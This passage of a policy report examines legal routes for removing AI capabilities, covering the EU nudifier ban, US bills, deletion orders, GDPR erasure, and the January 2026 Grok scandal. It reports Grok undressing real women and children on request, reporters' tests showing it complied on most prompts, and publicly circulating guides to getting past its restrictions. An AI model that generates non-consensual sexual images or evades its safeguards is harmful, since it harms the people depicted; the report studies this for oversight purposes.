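The recital is the part most relevant to capability removal, because it states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. The EU has banned selling a product that undresses people without consent, but it still permits a model that is capable of doing so. The recital's examples of safeguards are data cleaning, refusal training, prompt and output controls, classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, ways of detecting abuse, and procedures for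 reporting and acting on it. Only data cleaning would keep a model from learning the ability. Most of the others suppress the ability or restrict access to it, and providers may use any adequate combination.

The ban applies to systems rather than to models alone because whether a product generates fake nude images of real people depends on the model's weights, the filters around it, who may upload photographs and how the company responds to abuse. Banning the ability itself would also be hard, because a model that can draw realistic people and alter photographs already has most of what it needs to make such images, and both skills have many lawful uses.

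The drawback of this choice is how it treats open-weight models. If a developer publishes an image model and someone else turns it into a nudifier app and sells it, the seller is plainly in breach. The original developer's position is less clear. Under the recital, corrective measures should be reasonable given how a system is released, "such as open-source releases", and safeguards need to withstand only circumvention that requires no significant technical modification. Retraining the weights to remove refusals is probably a significant modification, so the ban may require less of the developers whose safeguards are easiest to remove.

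Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material is legally risky because a successful test produces illegal material. The amendment exempts uses that national law permits under a "without right" defence, and its recitals mention *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Whether a tester can be prosecuted still depends on the member state.

The AI Office enforces the ban where the same company or group develops both the model and the system, and where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine, with some exceptions. National authorities handle the rest. The amendment also comes close to creating a request procedure. A national authority can ask the AI Office to act against a system the office supervises, and the office must say within four months whether it intends to act or explain why it won't. The health ministry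 would want a procedure like this, but it would have to go through its country's market surveillance authority, and the procedure covers only systems.

The digital-rights network EDRi accepts that the harms are real, but its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) complains that legislators rushed the new prohibitions and bypassed the Act's existing review procedure for changing Article 5. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited within the EU. An EU-based provider could therefore remove a nudifier from its home market and keep selling it abroad, which would be an access restriction.

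### Whether unlearning would satisfy the Act

The recital's examples of safeguards do not include unlearning, though the list is open. Marino and colleagues, writing before the amendment, argue that unlearning could become a useful way to comply with the AI Act, but only if researchers and lawmakers close the gap between what the law requires and what the methods can do.

They use the word only for techniques that change a model's parameters, which excludes output filters. Their formal definition makes the same comparison with a retrained model as the one that Yoon and colleagues defend, but states the permitted difference in probabilities. For every set of possible results *B*, it requires that

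P(unlearned model in *B*) ≤ e^*ε* × P(retrained model in *B*) + *δ*

and the same with the two models exchanged. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, the two procedures produce identical ranges of models, and the unlearning is exact. If *ε* is 0.1 and *δ* is zero, no result can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other. For large models, nobody can afford to measure this directly, so researchers use substitutes such as test scores and simulated privacy attacks.

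The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in sensitive fields like medicine, to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate that risk. Neither duty requires closeness to a retrained model. A provider could match a retrained model exactly and still have a dangerous chatbot, or fall well short of that match and still comply with the Act.

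Marino and colleagues find six possible uses: improving accuracy, reducing bias, defending against attempts to extract confidential data, undoing deliberate contamination of the training data, reducing other risks from generated outputs, and complying with copyright law. The ministry's request belongs under "other risks". For accuracy, the legal standard can make the engineering easier, because a provider removing wrongly labelled examples may not need to find them all if accuracy rises to an appropriate level. The evidence on this is divided, though, and some studies suggest that removing only part of the bad data can backfire.

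They also think unlearning cannot cure some breaches. As they read the Act, a provider must meet its rules on the quality and handling of data for high-risk systems in the dataset itself, whatever it later does to the model. They would like lawmakers or courts to confirm this, and to say whether a provider that repairs its data must also remove the old data's effect from models it has already trained. If so, unlearning might be a cheaper alternative to retraining from scratch.

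The 2026 amendment has probably weakened the incentive to develop unlearning as a compliance tool, although the argument for doing so is reasonable. A provider that can comply with the image ban by using a good classifier has little legal reason to risk damaging its model by editing the weights.

### The United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, on advanced AI and security, in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) quotes section 3(c), which states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new AI models. The order also doesn't specify who may halt a deployment. Its only coercive provision is criminal and applies after the fact, instructing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

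The clause does not create a power, but it does not forbid one either. About a week after the order, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. OpenAI then delayed a model at the government's request, under voluntary agreements. According to Perez, state AI laws require companies to report, assess and disclose, but give nobody the power to interrupt a running system.

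Three proposals in Congress would give such demands a basis in statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
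| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| On what finding | That a model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards | Approval required before any advanced model's release | That a model fails government standards or seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Remedy | Blocking the model | Withholding approval | Blocking release, emergency halting orders, limits on the growth of capabilities, liability to third parties |

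Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so delay would hurt the provider. But under the revised FRONTIER Act, the government would have to act to keep a dangerous model off the market. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development, because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release.

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan announced the original, bipartisan FRONTIER Act on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, noted that it would also have overridden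 new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan's November version instead sets a federal minimum and adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that improve themselves (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte has not joined the new version.

None of the three, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would let an authority order a provider to remove a single named ability. The main remedy is to block the whole model. A regulator could still get a capability removed by threatening to block the model until, for example, the chatbot stopped explaining how to make toxins. The provider would have a strong reason to comply, but the regulator and provider would negotiate exactly what to remove under that threat, and nothing would guarantee antidote researchers a hearing.

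The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating capability itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. But the limits would apply to how fast models improve in general, so a model could stay within them while becoming very good at chemistry.

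Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills and see its timing as its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues do not describe an appeal route for any of the bills. A company can usually ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision, though the case could easily outlast the model's commercial life.

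### How rare stopping powers are

The lack of detail in these laws and bills is common internationally. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping an AI system in only seven. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

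Stopping a model is blunter than removing a capability, since it takes away advice on antidotes along with recipes for toxins. But the two need similar legal support. Perez argues that talk of a "kill switch" makes stopping a model sound like an engineering problem when much of the difficulty is institutional. Somebody has to decide who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. A law on capability removal would have to settle the same questions and also specify which capability to remove.

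Perez also looked at 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. Where a stop would have been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents that act on their own. Two language models from different companies coded the incidents under rules Perez fixed in advance, but judging whether someone could have stopped an incident involves a good deal of guesswork. If the pattern holds, a clearer power to demand changes would help more against fake intimate images than against runaway agents, which a regulator might have the authority but not the technical means to stop.

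## What orders to delete data and models have achieved

The powers described above are new, but regulators have long ordered companies to delete personal data, and some have ordered them to destroy models trained on it. Of the orders companies have had to obey, these *deletion orders* are the closest to a removal request. Most of the cases concern privacy, so they were usually about where a model's data came from rather than what the model could do.

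### Everalbum and Rite Aid

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company switched on face recognition for all mobile users outside three US states and the European Union, and gave them no way to turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The company settled the case in 2021, on terms set out in the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*.

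Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition for security in its shops, also settled with the FTC. A federal judge approved the terms in February 2024 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024).

| | Everalbum | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos to destroy | Those of users who had asked to close their accounts, within 30 days | All those used or collected for facial recognition, within 45 days |
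| Models to destroy | Any developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users, within 90 days | Any derived in whole or in part from those photos and videos, within 45 days |
| Copies held by others | No separate duty | Within 60 days, tell recipients other than government bodies to delete them, and demand written confirmation |
| Future use | Only with users' express consent, for products offered in the US | No facial recognition in shops, pharmacies or online retail for five years |
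| Proof of deletion | Written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury | Written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury |

Everalbum also had to destroy its *face embeddings*, lists of numbers that describe a face, for everyone who had not consented to them. For 20 years, the FTC can demand further sworn reports within ten days, inspect records, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. But the order did not require an outside expert to examine the company's remaining models for traces of the photos, so the proof is mostly the company's own statements, and it can be prosecuted for lying in them.

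The company, which renamed itself Paravision, reported a year later that it had made all the deletions on time. It had closed the app in September 2020, before the order. In the same report, Paravision said that it now sells face recognition to companies and governments, and that its technology ranked among the best in the world. It said it had trained this technology on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers whose contracts required them to obtain consent.

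If the report is accurate, the order worked as written. The company lost the models built on people's photos and kept the same capability using models built on other data. This is a good result for privacy, but it would not have helped a requester who wanted the company to stop recognising faces.

Rite Aid's five-year ban is much closer to a capability request because it covers any facial recognition system in the company's shops, whatever its training data. It also leaves room for some related uses, since the order's definitions exclude systems that identify employees at work and systems that medical staff use to treat patients, provided the people concerned consent. But the ban restricts where one company may use the technology and does not require anyone to build a model that can't recognise faces. Rite Aid could comply by switching the system off.

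Both companies agreed to their orders and waived the right to challenge them. The two cases therefore don't show whether a court would make an unwilling provider destroy a valuable model.

### Why the remedy fits small models better

The order to destroy models suited Everalbum's case because the company knew which app the photos had come from. The models also did only one job, so destroying them would affect few people outside the company.

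Under the same wording, a provider that trained a foundation model on a billion documents, one of them unlawfully obtained, would have developed the model "in part" with that document. It would have to destroy the whole model, ending every lawful use of it. In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), a law-review article on unlearning and privacy law, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad consider this extreme and arguably disproportionate. They cite the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who argues that courts should weigh how culpable the company was, how much the tainted data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy was available.

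Another difficulty is that deleting a model's weights does not affect the smaller models that developers have trained to imitate it, or products that already contain it. Rite Aid could write to the firms that had received its data, but the developer of an open-weight model usually has no list of the people who downloaded it.

### The European right to erasure

European law lets individuals act without waiting for a regulator to bring a case. The leading judgment is *Google Spain* (2014), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a complaint from Mario Costeja González. A Google search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of property to recover his social security debts. The court held that Google had to remove links from the results for a person's name if the information was inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, unless the public had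 a stronger interest in finding it. The newspaper could keep the notices online.

The court also ruled that the person concerned should send the request to Google, which examines it first. If Google refuses, the person can go to the national data protection authority or to court. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to erasure against companies and other organisations that control their data, with exceptions such as for freedom of expression. The organisation has one month to tell the person what it has done, or three if the requests are complex or numerous.

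This system handled requests to delist 3.2 million web addresses in its first five years, according to Google's own researchers. No authority could have examined them all, so a private company weighs privacy against the public interest, and the authorities see only the disputes. This is tolerable partly because Google can hide one link without affecting the others and restore it if a court disagrees, whereas a developer can do neither with a fact in a language model.

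### When the data is inside a language model

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Irish authority requested the opinion during a dispute with Meta over training on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

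The Opinion requires authorities to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous, rather than assume it is because it consists of numbers. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using reasonably likely means could get training subjects' personal data out of it, either by deliberate extraction or through ordinary questions. If a company trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the original breach does not make that operation unlawful. Otherwise, an authority can order the company to erase the unlawfully processed data. Where that isn't possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if this is proportionate.

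European authorities therefore have, in principle, a remedy as severe as the one in the Everalbum case, but they have little record of enforcement against chatbots. As of March 2026, the Forum counted only one final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of generative AI, and a court had just annulled it.

That decision came from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) gives the history. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or alter a model.

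On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the wrong authority had taken it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in the EU answers for its cross-border data processing mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main office. The Garante opened its sanction proceedings in January 2024, before the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment on 15 February. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches but kept its files on breaches it considered complete before that date. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and held that the Garante should have transferred the whole case because it had not yet reached a final decision.

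The Garante said in March that it could not consider an appeal until it saw the court's reasons, which the court published on 28 May. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Unless a higher court takes a different view, the three-year case has left no ruling on whether a provider may train a chatbot on people's data without asking them. It also shows that a provider can change which authority is in charge halfway through a case by opening an office elsewhere.

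Regulators got more from pressure than from penalties. Within weeks of the 2023 ban, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced age checks. The Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its training plans for nearly a year, and Meta then resumed with better ways to object and more filtering of outputs. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok after the Irish authority took it to court. The Forum rightly counts these as achievements, but they changed what companies would collect, disclose or filter. None required a company to remove anything from a model it had already trained.

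### What engineers told regulators in 2025

One reason is that the engineering is not ready. In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, brought together data protection regulators from around the world and four academics who research unlearning. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises the discussion.

The researchers agreed that developers were not routinely retraining models or editing weights to unlearn data. Most developers relied on filters instead, which is awkward for regulators where the law governs what data a company trains its model on.

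The researchers also described practical obstacles. To delete a person's address from the training data, a developer has to find every way someone has written it. Training a classifier to find every passage of one *Harry Potter* book is feasible, but doing so for every book may not be. Making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge about bioweapons could make it worse at science in general, or even at writing essays.

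As a compromise, developers could collect erasure requests and handle them together at the next scheduled retraining. One researcher doubted that this would work because developers may increasingly update an existing base model instead of training a new one from scratch, so the next full retraining might never come. Removing a lot of data at once could also damage the model.

Regulators asked how anyone would verify a removal, and were told that the test depends on the purpose. For a copyright complaint, testers should check whether the model still reproduces the text, and for a privacy complaint, whether it still reveals the facts in any wording. Either test gives a probability, although the law tends to treat data as either deleted or not.

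One of the researchers argued that the information stored in a model matters regardless of what the model normally outputs, while another was more worried that heavy constraints would make the model less useful.

### Unlearning as a way to comply

Hutson and colleagues want regulators to use unlearning anyway, as a partial remedy alongside fines, better data collection and, in bad cases, destroying models. They would match the method to the legal stakes, so a provider would use exact or mathematically certified unlearning for a formal takedown and filters for everyday safety. They insist that filters and refusal training cannot satisfy a duty to erase.

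The orders that Hutson and colleagues propose would be far more detailed than the one against Everalbum. An order would name the permitted techniques for removing the data's influence, require tests before and after, cover models derived from the original, and set deadlines. A provider that could not remove the influence in time would have to delete some or all of the model. The purpose is to give companies a reason to build models from which data's influence can be removed. For instance, they could split the training data into parts, train a sub-model on each, and retrain only the sub-model affected by a request. In one study the proposal cites, this took as little as 0.3% of the time needed for full retraining, with a slight loss of accuracy.

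But the strongest unlearning methods scale poorly to foundation models, as Hutson and colleagues acknowledge. Methods that need less computation leave traces and may create a new privacy risk. Someone who can compare a model's answers before and after unlearning can sometimes work out whose data the provider removed, more reliably than from the original model alone. The fallback, destroying the model, is also a weaker threat than it looks. A large provider may reasonably bet that no regulator will do that to a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one person's data, particularly when the people who made the proposal call it disproportionate.

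King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, consider the GDPR and similar laws "fundamentally incompatible" with how developers build foundation models. They note that people have little or no means of correcting or deleting their data after training, and they would put more weight on keeping personal data out of the training set.

### What carries over to capabilities

The health ministry that wants a chatbot to stop helping with toxins could use much of the erasure procedure. The provider would have a contact address for requests and a month to respond, with extra time for hard cases, and the ministry could appeal a refusal to an independent authority. The Italian case suggests settling which authority is responsible when the request arrives, so that the dispute doesn't restart if the provider later moves. The Rite Aid order could be a model for the expiry date and the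 list of protected uses.

The deadlines in deletion orders are harder to copy for requests to remove capabilities. A company can destroy a model in 45 days, but retraining one without specific knowledge can take months, and the retrained model may still fail the test.

Sworn statements also lose much of their value. An executive can truthfully swear that the company has deleted a set of photos and the models trained on them, but no such set exists for a capability like "help with toxins". An honest executive could swear only that the company carried out certain steps and that its testers did not find the capability afterwards.

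Erasure also relies on one person who cares about the outcome. Costeja González knew what he wanted hidden, had a right to ask, and could check the result by searching for his own name. Nobody is in that position when the request concerns a toxin recipe. The future victims don't know who they are, and the antidote researchers who would lose a useful tool may never hear of the request. A procedure for removing capabilities would have to specify who may represent each group, which privacy law has mostly not had to do.

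## The 2026 demands that Grok stop undressing people in images

Unlike the deletion orders, the complaints several governments made in January 2026 were about what a product could do. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into its social network X, was editing photographs to undress women and children, on request and in public. These victims knew they had been affected and could complain. Within two weeks the company had announced three restrictions, and reporters had tested what Grok could still do after each one.

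### The scale of the problem

X introduced the image-editing feature on 29 December 2025, according to Newswav. Users could alter a photograph of a real person by typing a request such as "remove her clothes". Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok's public account on X posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

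The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images to estimate how many were sexual. One model detected women, the other classified whether the picture was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated, with deliberate caution, that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65% as sexualised. It scaled this up to about 3 million of an estimated 4.6 million images (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). Its estimate is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and its definition included people in underwear or swimwear. The group did not examine the original photos or the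 prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented (Particle.news, *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*), so the 3 million figure is not a count of people undressed against their will.

The group's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which treats the middle of the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image meets the legal definition.

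*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that only 6% of the images in a separate sample of 20,000 showed public figures. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account. Almost all were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests. The paper's examples include teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina, and strangers who replied asking Grok to put them in a bikini.

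All these estimates cover only images that Grok's account posted publicly, not those people made privately on Grok's website or in its app.

### What the authorities asked for

Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was meeting its duties to protect users. X answered in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its internal documents on Grok, Fortune (2026) reported. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. India sent X a formal notice demanding action, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026).

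California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent a cease-and-desist letter ordering X and Grok to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. On 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

These demands named a harm, but none is known to have included test prompts, a pass mark or a list of legitimate edits to preserve, so X wrote its own specification. Ofcom first asked for an explanation and left the choice of remedy to X. The most specific wording came from 35 American state attorneys general, who asked how xAI would prevent non-consensual images of people "in bikinis, underwear, revealing clothing, or suggestive poses".

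### What the company changed

| Date | Announced change | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 8–9 January | Only paying users can have Grok's public account create or edit images | Access restriction |
| 14 January | Grok's public account no longer edits images of real people in revealing clothing, whoever asks | Suppression |
| 14 January | Nobody can use Grok within X to generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, in places where that is illegal | Access restriction |

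According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), the company made the first change to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. A subscription makes users easier to identify, which could help the police after abuse occurs. But the product can still do the same things for anyone willing to pay.

The Record's *Elon Musk’s X says it will block Grok from making sexual images* found X's 14 January announcement unclear about which uses X had prevented and which it had only blocked in some locations. Gizmodo explained that the rules depended on whether a user tagged Grok's public account or opened the Grok tab on X.

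X described the second change only as "technological measures", which could mean a filter on prompts, a classifier on finished images or further training. Classifying it as suppression is therefore an inference, but a fairly safe one. Quartz pointed out that blocking by location is an admission that the capability still exists. The company could conceivably have altered the model behind the public account and run a different one elsewhere, but it would still have kept a model that could undress people.

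Blocking by location also fitted what Ofcom had asked for. On 12 January the regulator noted that the law protects people in the UK and doesn't require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere see. Even a cooperative company will often only restrict access when a national regulator can demand protection only for its own residents.

### What testers could still produce

After the first change, The Verge used free accounts to test Grok's website, its app and the Grok tab on X. The restriction covered requests to the public account, but an "Edit image" button on every picture on X's desktop site still worked for everyone. The reporters got a range of edits, including one that fully undressed the person pictured.

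The changes of 14 January had a visible effect on the public account. Conger and colleagues found that it largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits instead. X's announcement had given bikinis as its example of revealing clothing. If the company built its filter around that example, this result was predictable, and a few test prompts about other clothes would have exposed the gap.

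The standalone app was worse. Diciu wrote for LBC that Guardian journalists used it to turn images of real, fully clothed women into clips of them stripping to bikinis, and could then post the clips on X. The restrictions on Grok's public account did not cover images that users made in the app and posted on X.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the most systematic test. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often saying that the person had not agreed. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced a sexualised image for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Only seven refusals across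 the whole test described the request as inappropriate.

When the reporters repeated the exercise on 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82%. With so few prompts, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had altered the model or its policies, and xAI didn't answer questions about it.

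The reporters gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama the same or nearly the same prompts, and all three declined every time. This is strong evidence that Grok's behaviour in January was not technically unavoidable. Other companies had already achieved the suppression regulators wanted, at least against people who made no attempt to get around the safeguards.

The test doesn't show that Grok broke the law in most of these cases. The reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which American statutes such as the Take It Down Act address. In Britain, sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February. X had promised to block generation only where it was illegal, so it may not have broken its promise if a reporter in London privately obtained such a picture in January.

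In June, a WIRED investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an elected American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the company behind Grok removed the links it was shown.

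But a company can stop generating new images and still leave the old ones online. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and even where X had removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct address. Regulators who want both problems fixed also have to demand the removal of existing images, for instance by setting a deadline for taking down reported ones.

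### Why British law covered only part of Grok

In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The Online Safety Act of 2023 broadly covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things.

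The law can therefore treat the same fake picture differently depending on where someone makes it. If Grok's public account posts it on X, where other users can see it, X must assess the risk of such images, take proportionate steps to prevent them and remove them quickly. If someone makes it in the standalone app and doesn't share it, those duties don't apply. If that unshared picture is pornographic, the provider must use effective age checks to keep children out, but the Act doesn't stop the provider from generating it for adults. So Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks.

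Legislators had written the law to address the circulation of harmful content, and it worked much less well against the ability to produce it. City AM reported on 16 February that Prime Minister Keir Starmer planned to change this by bringing AI chatbots under the Act. The EU went further with its ban on products that make such images.

Data protection law can apply to an app that online safety law does not cover, because a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data whether or not anyone shares the edited version. On 3 February, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened an investigation into X and xAI that covers both the development and the deployment of Grok. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

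### The company's defence

X's main defence was that users were responsible. Its safety account warned in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be punished, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. X also said it removed illegal material, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the authorities. According to a statement quoted by TechSpot, better filters and monitoring could prevent such images, but "no system is 100% foolproof".

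That last point is true, but it excuses only occasional failures, and Grok had failed on most of the Reuters prompts. Punishing users is also reasonable, and British law now does so. But it works only after someone has made the picture, and the police would have to pursue an enormous number of people, many of them abroad.

Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship". Critics in the United States have argued that enforcing British penalties against American companies erodes American free-speech law, and US courts are considering that argument in another case. The objection has some substance, because a crude filter would block harmless pictures of consenting adults in bikinis as well as altered images that mock politicians, which are an old form of satire. Ofcom said that blocking an entire site could affect freedom of expression and that it was unlikely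 to seek such orders routinely.

But the regulators' case was about consent. Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* quotes Starmer as saying, "Free speech is not the freedom to violate consent." Ofcom also insisted that it judges only whether platforms' precautions are adequate and does not tell them which posts to take down. The free-speech argument is a good reason to specify which edits must remain available, but a poor reason to let strangers undress a teenager who posted a selfie, and it has no force for sexualised images of children.

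### The investigations by December 2026

Eleven months after the scandal, the main British and European cases had not produced a decision. Ofcom's 14 October update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) narrowed the inquiry to illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could still sometimes see pornography on X, which the company fixed immediately. The regulator then set aside its assessment of X's duties to protect children without reaching a finding. The changes Ofcom lists are to X's age gates and had no direct connection with the Grok reports, although The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described the update as disclosing new restrictions on Grok.

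If Ofcom concludes that X probably broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider the company's reply before deciding. It could then require X to take specific steps and impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom got more measurable results from X on illegal hate and terrorist content. It accepted X's commitments in May, according to Digital Policy Alert, and X's first quarterly report showed that the company had met the agreed targets for reviewing reported content faster. Ofcom has announced no comparable targets for Grok's image editing, although X could just as easily report a failure rate on a fixed set of prompts every quarter.

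The European Commission had also not decided its case by 3 December, when Vergnolle argued that it would test whether the Digital Services Act works. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X had published three annual reports without assessing Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a closely related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to leave an AI feature out of their risk assessments by treating it as a separate product.

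### What moved the company

When X announced its most important restrictions on 14 January, the investigations were only days old and no regulator had reached a finding against it over Grok. California's cease-and-desist letter and the Commission's proceedings came afterwards. X was responding to threats, two national blocks, public outrage and calls to remove its apps from the app stores. It introduced the first restriction just as Ofcom's deadline expired, and the others within five days of Indonesia's block. The timing suggests that the prospect of losing markets mattered, but the effect of that prospect can't be separated from the effects of the threatened fines or the bad publicity.

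Authorities also eased their pressure in response to the announced changes. Ofcom called them "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok, while Reuters reporters were still obtaining sexualised images from it in January. Neither country's authorities answered Reuters' questions.

Outsiders could check what Grok's public account posted, but they had much less access to everything else. A later update to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023) records that Ofcom researchers tested X and the version of Grok inside it in February and March, using accounts Ofcom managed. Such accounts can reveal only how a product behaves, and the notice doesn't mention the standalone Grok app. Ofcom can also demand documents, so it may know more about X's safeguards than it has published. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh complains that X blocked research by the campaign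 group AlgorithmWatch into sexual deepfakes on the platform.

Nobody outside the company could therefore tell whether it had changed the model's weights, or how many sexualised images people were still making in private. Even the location-based block was hard to test. X didn't say which places it covered, so a tester who obtained a forbidden image couldn't tell whether the block had failed or had never applied in their location.

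## The 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the Grok case, some authorities eased their pressure while testers could still get the forbidden images. The US government was much tougher on Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In June 2026, it issued an order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, and it withdrew the order 18 days later, after government experts had tested a fix. This is the most complete known case of a demand that led to reinstatement, although the government never published what it wanted Anthropic to change.

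### One model, two products

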